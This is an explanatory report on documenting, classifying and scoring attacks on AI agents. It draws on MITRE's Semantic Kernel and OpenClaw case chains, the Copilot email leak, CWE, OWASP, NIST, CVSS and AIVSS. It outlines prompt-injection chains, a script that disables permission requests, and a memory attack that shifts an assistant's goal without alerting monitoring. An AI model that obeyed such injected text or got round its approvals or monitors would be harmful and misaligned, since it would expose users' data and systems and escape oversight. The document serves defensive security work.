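Semantic Kernel is Microsoft's open-source framework for building AI agents. In May 2026, Microsoft's own security researchers showed that a single prompt could make an agent built with it run an attacker's code. MITRE records this as case AML.CS0062, with six steps:

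1. Resource Development: the researchers wrote the prompt.
2. AI Model Access: they opened the agent's normal chat window.
3. Execution: the prompt made the model prepare a search with a malicious value.
4. Privilege Escalation: the agent called its search tool with that value.
5. Execution: the tool ran part of the value as Python code.
6. Impact: the code could take over the host computer.

The flaw, CVE-2026-26030, affected agents that used a particular search plugin with data held in memory. The plugin built its search filter as a line of Python and ran it, so a crafted value could escape from the filter and run as a command.

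"Prompt injection" would be an even less helpful label here than in the Copilot case. Such an agent is meant to pass a user's words to a search tool, and a model that did this perfectly could still deliver the malicious value. The most reliable place to stop the attack is step 5, where a programmer can make the tool compare values without running them as code. Programmers have known for decades not to run untrusted text, and this fix doesn't depend on how the model behaves.

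Microsoft has fixed the flaw in Semantic Kernel, but the fix may take longer to reach everyone than the one for Copilot. Copilot runs on Microsoft's servers, whereas companies that build products with Semantic Kernel would normally have to install the new version themselves. They may also need to check similar tools, since an earlier ATLAS case describes 20 flaws that allowed remote code execution in 11 other frameworks for building applications on language models.

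The Copilot attack needed a document from an outsider, a later question from the victim and a way to get data out, so a defender could look for it in several places, including incoming mail and outgoing web requests. Anyone who could chat with the agent could carry out the Semantic Kernel attack in one message. The best evidence of it would probably be an unusual search value in the agent's log of tool calls.

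### What recurred in the OpenClaw cases

When an organisation has recorded several attack chains, it can look for techniques that appear in more than one. MITRE (2026) did this for OpenClaw, a personal assistant that people run on their own devices and talk to through chat apps, and that can use tools and complete tasks without constant supervision. MITRE examined four attacks dated between 25 January and 3 February and published its results on 9 February.

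The last three columns come from the case records in the July 2026 release of ATLAS.

| Case | Steps | What happened | Prompt injection | Tool invocation | Changed configuration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exposed control panels (AML.CS0048) | 10 | A researcher found hundreds of control panels on the public internet, with passwords and access to tools | Yes | Yes | No |
| Poisoned add-on (AML.CS0049) | 12 | A researcher published an add-on with hidden instructions that made an agent run a command | Yes | Yes | No |
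| One-click takeover (AML.CS0050) | 9 | A web link stole an access token, switched off safety settings and ran commands on the computer | No | No | Yes |
| Remote control through a web page (AML.CS0051) | 18 | Hidden text on a page made the agent install lasting instructions and then fetch orders from the researchers | Yes | Yes | Yes |

MITRE mapped each attack to ATLAS and combined their routes in one graph. Sundar (2026), in *MITRE ATLAS OpenClaw Investigation Discovers New and Likeliest Techniques*, explains that the team used the patterns and the graph to identify "chokepoint techniques", which attacks tend to pass through. MITRE listed direct and indirect prompt injection, invoking an agent's tools and changing an agent's configuration as common techniques. It also added seven new techniques to ATLAS.

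MITRE didn't publish the counts behind this list. In the July records, prompt injection and tool invocation each appear in three of the four cases, and configuration changes appear in two. MITRE has revised some of the records since February, so its own counts may have differed.

Frequency alone can't explain the list, because writing a malicious prompt and using a misleading web address also appear in two cases each. MITRE may have preferred techniques that happen inside the victim's system, where a defender can act. But in February it listed the mitigations for configuration changes as "still under investigation".

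Blocking a common technique doesn't always stop the attacks that use it. Prompt injection appears in three cases, but blocking it would have fully stopped only two. In the third, the case of the exposed control panels, the researcher could read passwords for other services before sending any prompt, so blocking prompt injection would have prevented only the later steps. The one-click takeover didn't involve prompt injection. To find a chokepoint, a team has to remove the technique from each attack chain and check whether the attacker can still cause harm.

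The same check shows the limits of asking users for permission, which MITRE recommends as a defence against several of these techniques. In the poisoned add-on case, the agent asked before running a command, but the command used a web address that looked genuine, and the user approved the command. In the one-click case, the attacker's script turned off the permission requests. Defenders who rely on permission requests should also protect the settings that control them and make the requests harder to misread.

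Four cases are also a small sample, and researchers carried out all of them. They are better evidence of what security researchers thought to try in the first weeks of a popular product than of techniques "that adversaries rely on", as Sundar describes the chokepoints. Criminals might prefer the exposed control panels, which gave access to passwords with little effort. The findings are a reasonable basis for deciding what to test first on a similar agent, but not for estimating how often real attackers use each technique.

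### When a chain is worth writing

Recording a chain takes more work than recording a one-line finding. The Copilot record has 12 steps with four entries each, or 48 in total, compared with five fields in Microsoft's scheme. Someone also has to collect evidence for every step, which may come from a mail server, a retrieval log and a browser. Attack Flow, from MITRE's Center for Threat-Informed Defense, can help with the drawing by turning evidence from an incident into a connected diagram.

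More entries also mean more chances for error. For the exposed control panels, MITRE describes a researcher who prompted the agent directly but labels the step as indirect injection. The number of steps depends on who writes the record. MITRE divides the Copilot attack into 12 steps, Reddy and Gujral divide it into six, and Ravia counts three main vulnerabilities, so a longer chain is not necessarily a more sophisticated attack.

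How quickly MITRE creates a record may depend more on its priorities than on the record's length. It created its 18-step OpenClaw record three days after the date it gives for the demonstration. It created the Copilot record on 30 June 2026, more than a year after the flaw became public. A defender who waited for the ATLAS version would have started checking other products for the same gaps a year late.

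One careful sentence is enough to record many findings. For example, Semantic Kernel's developers would get most of what they need from "The search tool runs part of the model's input as Python code". The Copilot flaw needs more than one sentence because the attack used the retrieval system, the output filter, the chat display and Teams, which were controlled by different developers. If the Teams developers had received only "indirect prompt injection leaks data", they could reasonably have assumed that another team was responsible for fixing it.

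The law firm's team might have hundreds of successful runs after testing its 55 cells, and writing a chain for each would waste time. The team could write one chain for each distinct route to a leaked letter, and record each rude answer or repeated success in a single line. It could also leave out the attacker's preparations and the final harm, which would shorten the Copilot record from 12 steps to eight.

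The team can then use the chain to reduce work in later tests. For example, it can check whether the assistant's display loads outside images by putting a harmless image address in an answer and seeing whether the team's server receives a request. This test needs no hidden instructions, and the display should behave the same way each time, so a few runs are enough. The team can keep the 149 runs for the steps that depend on the model.

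## Naming the weakness behind an attack

The law firm's developers can see from an attack chain where to intervene, but many chains may depend on the same flaw. If the email assistant can't tell instructions from material it should only read, an attacker can exploit that with hidden text in an email, a forged search result in a case file or a malicious calendar invitation, and can reword each of them every day. A team that sorts its findings by weakness instead of technique would treat these as one problem, and might need only four or five repairs to address a hundred successful runs.

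Some findings, such as the Copilot leak, need more than one label. Testers can look for labels in CWE, the OWASP Top 10 for LLM applications and NIST's taxonomy of attacks, but only CWE is a catalogue of weaknesses.

### CWE's entries for AI

MITRE writes CWE entries at several levels of detail. A Class entry is very abstract, while a Base entry has enough detail to suggest how to detect and prevent the flaw. MITRE prefers Base entries for recording root causes. Its CWE selection *Weaknesses Related to AI/ML Products*, released in April 2026, contains 17 weaknesses, four of which are specific to AI.

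| Entry | The flaw, in short | Level |
|---|---|---|
| CWE-1039 | A system that recognises things such as images or sounds can't cope with inputs that someone has altered to mislead it | Class |
| CWE-1426 | A product doesn't check a generative model's output well enough against its security, content or privacy policy | Base |
| CWE-1427 | A product builds prompts from outside data in a way that leaves the model unable to tell a user's input from the developer's instructions | Base |
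| CWE-1434 | A product runs a generative model with settings that cause too many wrong or unexpected outputs | Base |

The three Base entries are recent. Cisco dates CWE-1426 to the July 2024 release of version 4.15. MITRE added CWE-1427 in November 2024 and CWE-1434 in September 2025.

MITRE's *News & Events* (2026) announced CWE 5.0, the newest edition, on 28 October. This edition added 16 weaknesses, bringing the total to 956, but MITRE's list of changes shows no new member in the group for AI-specific weaknesses. The new format does let MITRE record the phase of AI development in which a flaw arises, which could eventually help separate flaws in training from flaws in the product around the model.

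CWE-1426 is easy to apply but often too broad. It fits a leaked letter, an invented court case and a recipe for a crime, because each reached the user after passing an inadequate check. A developer given this label knows to add a check, but not what the check should look for. The tester therefore also has to name the specific fault, for example "the output filter misses one of the ways to write a link".

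CWE-1434 is narrower, and testers can check for it by experiment. One setting it covers is temperature, which controls how random the model's choice of words is. If the assistant invents case citations in 8% of runs at a high temperature and 1% at a low one, the setting is a plausible weakness. If the rate stays at 8% at the low temperature, the tester should look for a different weakness. MITRE's definition requires an "unacceptably high" rate of errors but gives no threshold, so the firm has to set its own.

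### The entry for prompt injection

MITRE's *CWE-1427* lists "prompt injection" as an alternate name but notes that the term describes an attack. Its main example is a small program that asks a model to explain the difference between two CWE numbers. An attacker types a number followed by an instruction to write a pirate poem, and the model explains the difference and writes the poem. MITRE fixes this by rejecting any input that isn't a CWE number.

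That works because every valid input has the same form. The law firm's assistant must accept whatever a client might write, so its developers have no pattern to enforce. MITRE rates input cleaning as highly effective against this weakness, which is believable for a number field but doubtful for email. It gives only a moderate rating to building prompts that clearly mark which text comes from the developer and which from the user.

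MITRE also advises repeating each test several times, which the firm's team already does, and testing again whenever the model changes. The advice to test again after a change affects the label, because a developer who closes a CWE-1427 finding after one successful retest has evidence only about the current model.

Indirect injection is the hardest case to label. In its longer description, MITRE covers RAG and warns that any untrusted outside source may be malicious, which seems to include a scammer's email. But in its notes for people who assign the label, MITRE warns that a different CWE may be needed if the product took text from a third party it shouldn't have trusted, or if the real problem is jailbreaking, and it doesn't name a replacement. Two careful testers could therefore label the same email attack differently, one because the prompt didn't separate instructions from data, the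 other because the email should never have reached the prompt.

These two descriptions lead to different repairs. Marking outside text more clearly addresses CWE-1427, while excluding email from unknown senders corrects a decision about trust. A tester who can't tell which was at fault should describe both and use CWE-1427 only for the unclear marking.

MITRE acknowledged in its April 2026 notes that people still struggle to distinguish common attacks on AI from the underlying weaknesses, partly because most research concentrates on attacks. The weakness's number also does little to help developers find a defence. MITRE's *Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting* shows that D3FEND, its catalogue of defensive techniques, has no related countermeasure for the weakness.

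### Ordinary weaknesses in AI products

The other 13 weaknesses in MITRE's selection come from ordinary software. They include server-side request forgery (CWE-918), missing authorisation (CWE-862) and running with more privileges than necessary (CWE-250). MITRE observes that many public reports of AI vulnerabilities involve common weaknesses of this kind.

The Semantic Kernel attack, for example, matches CWE-95, a flaw in which a program evaluates input as code without making it safe first. Given that label, the developers would look at the line in the search tool that runs the value, whereas CWE-1427 would have them look at the prompt.

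Sometimes both labels are right because the attacker has to exploit one weakness to reach the next, which MITRE calls a "chain". One of its examples for CWE-1427 is a library that turned questions into database commands. An attacker used prompt injection to change the code the library produced for a chart, and the library then ran that code (CWE-94). Fixing either weakness would stop that attack, but only the fix to the code execution would still work if another prompt injection succeeded.

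### How OWASP chooses its ten

OWASP's list is instead meant to help teams decide what to worry about first. OWASP (2026) published the current edition in August, with contributions from hundreds of practitioners. Practitioners' votes have always determined the ranking.

ReversingLabs reports that this time the project also used incident data, collecting records of 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases and a database of AI harms. Automated classifiers found 6,639 with enough detail to sort. The vote counted for three-quarters of the final ranking and the incidents for one-quarter, because the project leaders didn't want one noisy year of data to outweigh the practitioners' judgment.

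The ten entries don't all describe the same sort of thing. The table below lists them in the order given in SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications*. The right-hand column sorts them by the terms used in a finding, though a few could reasonably go elsewhere.

| Rank | OWASP entry | Closest term in a finding |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Prompt injection | Technique |
| 2 | Sensitive information disclosure | Impact |
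| 3 | Excessive agency | Weakness |
| 4 | Supply chain | A route into the system |
| 5 | Data and model poisoning | Technique |
| 6 | Unbounded consumption | Impact, or the missing limit that allows it |
| 7 | Misinformation | Impact |
| 8 | Hidden context exposure | Impact, or the decision to put secrets there |
| 9 | Vector and embedding weaknesses | Weaknesses in one component |
| 10 | Improper output handling | Weakness |

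The mixture follows from the list's purpose, which is to set priorities. A manager who fears losing client records and an engineer who fears injection can each vote for their main concern, even if they have the same incident in mind. This does little harm for setting priorities, but it is a problem when counting findings by OWASP entry, because an email that makes an assistant leak a letter belongs under at least the first two entries.

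The overlap may have affected OWASP's own data. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* reports that injection kept first place despite relatively few recorded cases. Advait Patel, a security engineer quoted by ReversingLabs, takes the low count as a sign that defences are working. The count could also be low because of how incidents are classified. A report that a chatbot exposed customer data may omit how the attacker did it, and a classifier would then file it under disclosure.

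Practitioners, by contrast, didn't rank misinformation highly, but it appears often in the incidents and rose from the bottom of the list to seventh place. This difference is useful to testers because security specialists may pay too little attention to failures that need no attacker.

OWASP's ranking is a poor guide to the order in which to repair weaknesses. Improper output handling fell from fifth place to tenth, even though OWASP widened the entry to include software that fetches links automatically. Patel warns that it fell because other entries had become more urgent, not because the risk had shrunk. The Copilot attack relied on this flaw, which developers can repair without changing the model. A team that worked strictly down the list would reach one of the most reliable repairs last.

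Even when an entry names a weakness, people may disagree about whether it is a flaw. OWASP uses "excessive agency" for a system with more functions, permissions or autonomy than it needs. Larry Maccherone, founder of Lumenize, objects that an AI system needs considerable freedom to find and repair its own security gaps. His objection hardly applies to the law firm's assistant, which doesn't need to email strangers to summarise a letter. Because the category can be disputed, though, a finding should also name the unnecessary permission.

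### How NIST sorts attacks

NIST's AI 100-2 is a taxonomy of attacks, with a glossary and a review of the research. The 2025 edition separates predictive from generative systems and considers four properties of an attack:

- **Learning stage:** whether the attacker acts while the model is being trained or after people have started using it.
- **Goal:** whether he wants to make the system unavailable, corrupt its results, obtain private information or misuse it.
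- **Capability:** what he can control, such as training data, the model itself, the questions it receives or the documents it reads.
- **Knowledge:** whether he knows the model's internals fully, partly or not at all.

Misuse is the important additional goal for attackers of generative models. Someone who jailbreaks a chatbot to get instructions for a crime doesn't stop the system, corrupt its data or expose its secrets, so the attack fits none of the three older goals. An attacker's ability to control documents also matters more for these models. A scammer who emails an AI assistant can't prompt it directly or alter its training, but he can place text where the assistant will read it.

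A tester can use these properties to judge how realistic an attack is. An injection that needs only one email from a stranger deserves more attention than one that needs a copy of the model's weights, even if both leak the same letter. Neither CWE nor OWASP's list distinguishes the two cases by what the attacker needs.

In *Securing AI Systems*, Kiribuchi, Zenitani and Semitsu (2025) found NIST's taxonomy hard to use because it lists some attacks more than once. In their example, Indirect Prompt Injection (NISTAML.015) and Misaligned Outputs (NISTAML.027) are the same attack listed under two different goals. Model poisoning has three numbers. The researchers, who work for Japan's AI Safety Institute and its parent agency, prefer to classify attacks by technical method. Their single category for prompt injection corresponds to six of NIST's numbers.

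Their scheme is better for counting methods, but it omits the attacker's goal, which the law firm would want to know. Keeping NIST's numbers and counting each attack once is therefore sensible. NIST's missing categories are a more serious problem. Kiribuchi and colleagues found no NIST category for code injection or for retraining a model to remove its safeguards, so the Semantic Kernel attack and an important attack on open-weight models would have no precise label.

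### One email, four sets of labels

In the Copilot leak, an outsider's email made the assistant send an employee's data to an attacker. The leak fits several labels in each scheme, and the CWE, OWASP and NIST labels below are based on an interpretation of their definitions.

| Scheme | Labels for the leak | What a reader learns | What a reader would miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| CWE | CWE-1427 for the prompt, CWE-1426 for the link filter, CWE-918 for the Teams service | The parts that developers could repair | The order of events and the data at risk |
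| OWASP | Prompt injection, sensitive information disclosure, improper output handling | Why the leak deserves attention | Which component failed |
| NIST | Indirect Prompt Injection (NISTAML.015), Compromising Connected Resources (NISTAML.039) | What the attacker controlled and wanted | How the data left the system |
| CVE | CVE-2025-32711 | Which product had the flaw | Most of the chain |

CWE is the most useful of the four to a developer, but only if all three entries are used, because CWE-1427 covers only the prompt. MITRE's warning about indirect injection applies here too, since Copilot arguably shouldn't have used a stranger's email to answer a question about internal matters. Only the chain, not the CWE entries, shows that the researchers needed a particular combination of flaws.

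The OWASP labels would suit a report to the firm's managers, because they connect the leak to risks that other companies take seriously and the second label is a plain description of the harm. A developer would learn little from them. "Vector and embedding weaknesses" could be a fourth label, because the email had to match the user's question before Copilot would retrieve it, but adding it would make the list even less specific.

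Under NIST's properties, the finding is an attack after deployment, aimed at private information, by someone who controlled one document and couldn't see inside the model. This describes the threat well, but it would be just as true if the attacker had used a clickable link instead of an image, and the two versions need different fixes.

The CVE record identifies one flaw in one product, so customers, journalists and researchers can be sure they are discussing the same thing. Microsoft describes the flaw as "AI command injection" that lets an unauthorised attacker disclose information over a network. The phrase suggests ordinary command injection (CWE-77), the parent of CWE-1427. The description doesn't mention that retrieval, a link format and Teams were all involved.

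OWASP has extended its mappings to CWE, ATLAS and NIST, which saves some work when a team needs several labels. But the mappings can't supply details that the tester never wrote down. The law firm's team should choose its CWE entries from the chain first, then add the OWASP and NIST labels for readers who need them.

### A failure that CWE can't name

The text-to-image generator in Microsoft's tests followed gender stereotypes when the prompt didn't specify a person's gender. CWE has no entry for bias. Of its four AI entries, CWE-1426 comes closest, because the maker could have a content policy on how the generator should portray people. But that entry concerns outputs that break a policy, and any single picture of a male boss would be acceptable, so a filter that checked each picture separately would pass all 50 pictures.

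CWE-1434 would fit only if a setting caused the pattern. A tester could check this by varying the settings and counting again, but if the generator learned the stereotype from its training pictures, changing the settings is unlikely to remove it. NIST's taxonomy doesn't fit because it requires an attacker and this case had none. OWASP's poisoning entry would wrongly suggest that someone had tampered with the data.

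AVID, the public database of AI vulnerabilities, does have suitable labels. Krawczyk and colleagues reproduce a report on a language model that judges whether a sentence is positive or negative. The model's results for the neutral sentence "This film was filmed in [country]" changed with the country named. AVID gives the report three labels: Bias/Discrimination (E0100), Group Fairness (E0101) and the deployment stage. The image generator could have the same labels.

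This improves on Microsoft's "model bias" because it distinguishes unfair treatment of groups from unfair treatment of individuals. AVID also has a category for psychological safety, which would suit the chatbot that might harm a distressed user. However, these labels describe effects and don't identify the cause of the bias. The deployment stage shows only where someone noticed the bias, and the cause may lie much earlier, in the choice of training pictures.

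AVID is also small. Krawczyk and colleagues counted 40 vulnerabilities and 10 reports on its website, so a team is unlikely to find an earlier case that resembles its own. The most useful record for the generator would combine the AVID labels with the measurement: the prompts, the number of men and women in each set of 50 pictures, and the proportion that the company considers right. A developer could repeat that measurement after changing the training data to see whether the proportions of men and women had shifted.

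### Whether an injection is a vulnerability at all

The CVE programme defines a vulnerability, roughly, as an instance of a weakness in a product that someone can exploit to harm confidentiality, integrity or availability. The Copilot leak meets that definition because an outsider could obtain private data. The grandma jailbreak is harder to classify because the user gets an answer the developer wanted to withhold, but nobody loses data and the product keeps working.

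Supporters of CVE numbers for injection can point to flaws that companies have already recorded and fixed. GCVE's *Common Weakness Enumeration*, a page in a public vulnerability database, lists 19 CVE records that cite CWE-1427. The newest, from October 2026, is for a flaw in the software platform GitLab that let a logged-in user put text into an AI agent's instructions, which could cause unintended commands to run. Customers can compare their version with the repaired ones to decide whether to update.

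Nineteen is a tiny share of a register that gains tens of thousands of records a year, but it counts only the records whose writers chose this weakness. Three of the others show what companies repaired:

| Product | What an attacker could do | First repaired version |
|---|---|---|
| GitLab (February 2025) | Use prompt injection to read a private issue, an entry in a project's list of tasks and faults | 17.6.5, 17.7.4 or 17.8.2, depending on the release |
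| Eclipse Theia, a tool for programmers (June 2026) | Supply a project whose files changed the AI agent's standing instructions | 1.71.0 |
| Amazon's Strands Agents Tools (August 2026) | Get past the step at which a user approves a command | 0.8.0 |

OWASP drew some of its incident data from vulnerability databases, so if companies don't register injections there, injection will look rarer in the next ranking than it is.

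The case against is that the model has no equivalent of the parameterised queries that stop SQL injection. Jason Soroko of the security company Sectigo concludes that every defence lowers an attack's chance of success but none brings it to zero. Steve Wilson, who co-chairs OWASP's project, recalls that careful developers once seemed able to avoid most prompt injection, but he now considers it unavoidable.

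If Soroko is right, a CVE record that lists a repaired version could mislead customers, who would install the update and believe the problem was fixed even though the attack would still work with a differently worded email. And if every product built on a language model has the flaw, giving each case a CVE number would produce little more than a list of those products. On this view, injection is a known property of the technology, and designers should plan for it as they plan for users who choose bad passwords.

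However, a flaw doesn't need a complete repair to receive a CVE number. Spectre, made public in 2018, exploited the way modern processors guess which instructions to run next. It affected a whole class of products, and updates reduced the danger without removing the underlying design. It still received CVE numbers, which companies used to coordinate the updates. The argument from the model class is therefore a reason not to call some repairs "fixed", but it isn't a reason to leave the flaw unrecorded.

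The repairs in the table suggest that the vulnerability in each case can be described as a fault in the product that gave a successful injection its effect. GCVE's *Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting* describes Theia as loading the project's prompt files automatically, which a developer can stop without making the model more resistant to injection. In the Amazon case, GCVE places the flaw in the shell tool, which a developer can also change. GCVE gives less detail about GitLab's private issues, but an access check outside the model would be an obvious candidate for the repair.

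Dave Hayes of the security company FusionAuth similarly says that nobody can guarantee that a model won't be fooled, but developers can set firm limits on what it may do afterwards. OWASP's 2026 edition is built on the same assumption, and its leaders advise teams to improve the system around the model instead of trying to build a model that nobody can manipulate.

Companies' rules for handling reported flaws tend to depend on the attack's effect. When Google launched a bounty programme for AI flaws in October 2025, it offered to pay for injections that leaked a victim's data or acted on the victim's account. It directed reports of jailbreaks and other content problems to the feedback forms in its products. Microsoft gave the Copilot leak a CVE number even though customers had no update to install. These rules can change quickly, so testers should read a company's current policy before reporting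 anything.

The distinction is clear enough for most of the law firm's findings. If hidden instructions in an email make the assistant forward a client's letter, the attack harms someone other than the attacker and belongs in a vulnerability report. A lawyer who gets the assistant to swear at him has found a content failure, which the team can record with its success rate and send to whoever maintains the model.

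The dishonest employee who jailbreaks the assistant to send emails he isn't allowed to send is a harder case. If his attack is labelled a "jailbreak", the developers might reject it as a known limit of language models. But the attack works only if the mail tool fails to check his permissions, a weakness called missing authorisation (CWE-862). Developers can add that check, and jailbreaking the assistant would then no longer let him send the emails.

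## Rating severity when an attack works only some of the time

Once the law firm's team has named the weaknesses behind its findings, a severity rating helps the developers decide which to repair first. Many companies also set repair deadlines by severity, so a rating can determine whether a flaw remains for another week or another three months.

The usual severity rating is a CVSS score. FIRST, the non-profit that owns CVSS, divides the scores into four bands: Low (0.1 to 3.9), Medium (4.0 to 6.9), High (7.0 to 8.9) and Critical (9.0 to 10).

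### How CVSS scores the Copilot leak

In version 3.1 of CVSS, a scorer makes eight choices. Four concern how easily someone can exploit the flaw, and three concern the harm to confidentiality (who can read the data), integrity (whether the data is still correct) and availability (whether the system still works). The remaining choice, scope, records whether the harm spreads beyond the flawed component.

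GCVE (2025) reproduces two sets of choices for CVE-2025-32711, the Copilot leak, one from Microsoft and one from the US National Vulnerability Database (NVD), which NIST runs.

| Input | Microsoft | NVD |
|---|---|---|
| Where the attacker can be | Anywhere on the network | Anywhere on the network |
| Complexity of the attack | Low | Low |
| Privileges the attacker needs | None | None |
| Action by a user | None | None |
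| Scope | Changed | Unchanged |
| Harm to confidentiality | High | High |
| Harm to integrity | Low | None |
| Harm to availability | None | None |
| Score | 9.3 (Critical) | 7.5 (High) |

Each choice has a fixed weight. The first four are the same in both columns, so both have the same exploitability:

8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85 = 3.89

For the harm, High counts as 0.56, Low as 0.22 and None as 0. CVSS combines the three values in this way:

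1 − (1 − confidentiality) × (1 − integrity) × (1 − availability)

NVD's metric choices give an impact sub-score of 0.56. With unchanged scope, CVSS multiplies this by 6.42 to get an impact score of 3.60. Adding the exploitability score gives 7.48, which rounds up to 7.5.

Microsoft's choices give 1 − 0.44 × 0.78 = 0.657. Changed scope has a different formula:

impact = 7.52 × (0.657 − 0.029) − 3.25 × (0.657 − 0.02)¹⁵ = 4.72

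score = 1.08 × (4.72 + 3.89) = 9.3

Scope affected the score more than integrity did. NVD's score would have been 8.6 if it had changed only the scope, and 8.2 if it had changed only the integrity rating.

Both sets of choices are defensible. Copilot read an employee's emails and files, which one scorer could treat as separate systems and another as parts of the same product. The attacker changed Copilot's answer, which suggests some loss of integrity, but not the stored data.

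The disagreement affects customers because websites repeat different scores. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), from Spain's cybersecurity institute, shows 9.3, while Intruder's *CVE-2025-32711* shows 7.5. Two companies with the same rules could therefore set different deadlines for fixing the same flaw.

Such disagreements are common for ordinary software too. *CVSS v3.1 Statistics for VulDB as of 10/10/2025* (NIST, 2025) compares NIST's scoring choices with those of VulDB, another vulnerability database. The figures appear to cover 40 flaws with eight choices each, and the two agreed on 197 of the 320 choices, or 61.6%. For one flaw, VulDB rated all three kinds of harm Low, while NIST rated them High because the description listed nothing that would limit the damage.

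### Where CVSS fits badly

CVSS has no input for success rate. The closest input is Attack Complexity, which a scorer rates High if success depends on conditions outside the attacker's control. A model's randomness is arguably one of those conditions. Changing only that rating to High would lower Microsoft's score for the Copilot leak from 9.3 to 7.5, whether the attack worked 90% of the time or 1%.

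Repeated attempts raise an attacker's overall chance of success, so a low success rate protects a system only if he can't keep trying, for example because the firm's mail filter blocks him after his first failure. The team should therefore choose High complexity only when retries are difficult or risky for the attacker. It should also always write the success rate next to the score, because a repair that cut the rate from 60% to 2% might leave the score unchanged, and the developers would otherwise get no credit for it.

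EPSS, a figure that some websites show beside the CVSS score, estimates the chance that anyone will exploit a flaw in the next 30 days. GCVE still lists 7.2% for the Copilot leak, higher than for about 94% of flaws, though Microsoft fixed it long ago. That figure doesn't help a tester estimate whether a single malicious email will work.

Harmful content is a bigger problem. If a chatbot encourages a distressed user to hurt himself, a scorer can reasonably choose None for all three kinds of harm, which makes the score 0 however easily users can trigger the reply. The scorer could argue that a bad answer is a minor loss of integrity, which would give 5.3 if anyone online can trigger the flaw. But a chatbot that swears at its users would then get the same score.

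The three properties cover many attacks on AI. Kiribuchi and colleagues link their eleven attack types to effects such as information leaks and exhausted resources, and sort those effects by the same properties. Intigriti, a company that runs bug bounty programmes, considers CVSS the right tool for many AI security findings but not for safety.

Severity is also hard to rate for agents because the damage a flaw can do depends on the agent's permissions. The company that builds an agent framework can't know whether a customer will connect it to a lunch menu or a payroll system. Customers can use optional CVSS inputs to adjust a score to their own circumstances, but INCIBE and Intruder show the base score, without those adjustments.

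### AIVSS, a score for agents

OWASP's Agentic AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS) raises the CVSS score according to what the agent can do. *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System* (Huang, 2026) introduced the current version in March.

AIVSS requires a CVSS 4.0 score. CVSS 4.0 replaces scope with separate ratings for harm to the vulnerable system and harm to other systems, which would settle part of the disagreement over the Copilot leak. However, INCIBE's page lists the leak's CVSS 4.0 score as awaiting analysis.

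The tester gives the agent 0, 0.5 or 1 for each of ten traits. OWASP defines the ends of each scale roughly as follows.

| Trait | 0 | 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | A person approves every action | Acts alone in live or critical systems |
| Tools | None, or tools that only read | Broad and powerful tools |
| Language | Takes only structured input | Plain-language prompts drive its actions |
| Context | Ignores its surroundings | Acts on many signals from them |
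| Non-determinism | Always behaves the same way | Varies widely, with weak safeguards |
| Opacity | Fully traceable | Nobody can trace why it acted |
| Persistence | No memory | Long-term memory across sessions |
| Identity | One fixed account | Can take on other roles as it runs |
| Multi-agent | Works alone | Works in a complex group of agents |
| Self-modification | Fixed settings | Can change its tools or run code it writes |

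Two formulas then produce the score:

uplift = (10 − CVSS) × (sum of traits ÷ 10) × threat multiplier

AIVSS = (CVSS + uplift) × mitigation factor

The threat multiplier is 1 if attackers already exploit the flaw, 0.97 if someone has published a working method, and 0.5 if neither is true. OWASP recommends 0.97 by default, because other people can reuse an attack written in plain language with little preparation. The mitigation factor is 1 for weak or absent defences, 0.83 for partial ones and 0.67 for strong ones.

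One of OWASP's worked examples is an attack on an assistant with long-term memory. Over many conversations, the attacker gradually shifts the assistant's goal until it gives inaccurate answers without alerting the monitoring system. The attack takes skill and does little direct harm, so its CVSS 4.0 score is only 2.1.

OWASP gives the assistant 0.5 for autonomy and 1 each for language, context, non-determinism, opacity, persistence and self-modification. The other three traits get 0, for a total of 6.5:

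uplift = 7.9 × 0.65 × 0.97 = 4.98

AIVSS = 2.1 + 4.98 = 7.1

The finding moves from Low to High, although the attack and its direct effects are the same under both systems. About 70% of the new score comes from the assistant's traits. In such cases, OWASP advises developers to restrict the agent, for example by shortening its memory, rather than concentrate on the technical flaw.

The result depends heavily on giving the assistant a full point for self-modification, which is doubtful. OWASP's definitions reserve a full point for agents that can change their tools or control flow, or write and run code, and give 0.5 to agents that can change only their prompts or settings. The assistant in the example only changes its goal. With 0.5 for self-modification, its AIVSS score would be 6.7, which is Medium.

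AIVSS also has no input for success rate. OWASP writes that agents' varied behaviour calls for thinking in terms of probability, but the formula only adds points for that variation. So if the other inputs are equal, an attack that works every time on a predictable agent can score lower than one that works 5% of the time on an unpredictable agent.

The effect of permissions is uneven too. In another of OWASP's examples, an agent with internal coding tools has a CVSS score of 9.4 and an AIVSS score of 9.9. Reducing its ratings for autonomy and tools from 1 to 0 would lower the AIVSS score only to 9.8, because the formula can add at most 0.6 to a CVSS score of 9.4. The tester would have to reassess the CVSS score as well to show the benefit of the restriction. The CVSS score already includes harm to other systems the agent can reach, so AIVSS partly counts the agent's access twice.

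Strong defences have a much larger effect and would reduce the same 9.9 to 6.6, well below the CVSS score that OWASP describes as the floor. OWASP calls the 0.67 factor provisional and plans to adjust it as companies report how well their defences work.

Three of OWASP's ten examples are Critical under CVSS, while under AIVSS seven are Critical and the other three are High. OWASP chose the examples to illustrate serious risks, so everyday findings may be spread more widely across the severity bands. But if most of a team's findings are rated Critical, the scores won't help it choose where to start.

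### Microsoft's tables

Microsoft instead looks the flaw up in a table and rates its severity as Critical, Important, Moderate or Low. Marshall, Parikh and colleagues (2019) wrote an early guide for sorting AI flaws at the company, and the present system dates from Microsoft's *Updating our Vulnerability Severity Classification for AI Systems* (2023).

| What an attacker can do | Deciding condition | Severity |
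|---|---|---|
| Use prompt injection to steal another user's data or act with that user's privileges | No click needed | Critical |
| The same | One or more clicks needed | Important |
| Copy the model through its answers | Model is confidential / general / public | Critical / Important / Low |
| Reconstruct records from the training data | Data is confidential / general / public | Important / Moderate / Low |
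| Extract another user's input | Input is confidential / general or public | Important / Low |
| Find out whether a record was in the training data | Data is confidential / general or public | Moderate / Low |

A tester can apply the first two rows without arithmetic. The final version of the Copilot attack loaded an image automatically, so it would be Critical. The earlier version, which required the victim to click a link, would be Important. Requiring a click would also lower Microsoft's CVSS score from 9.3 to 8.2, so both systems lower the rating by one level.

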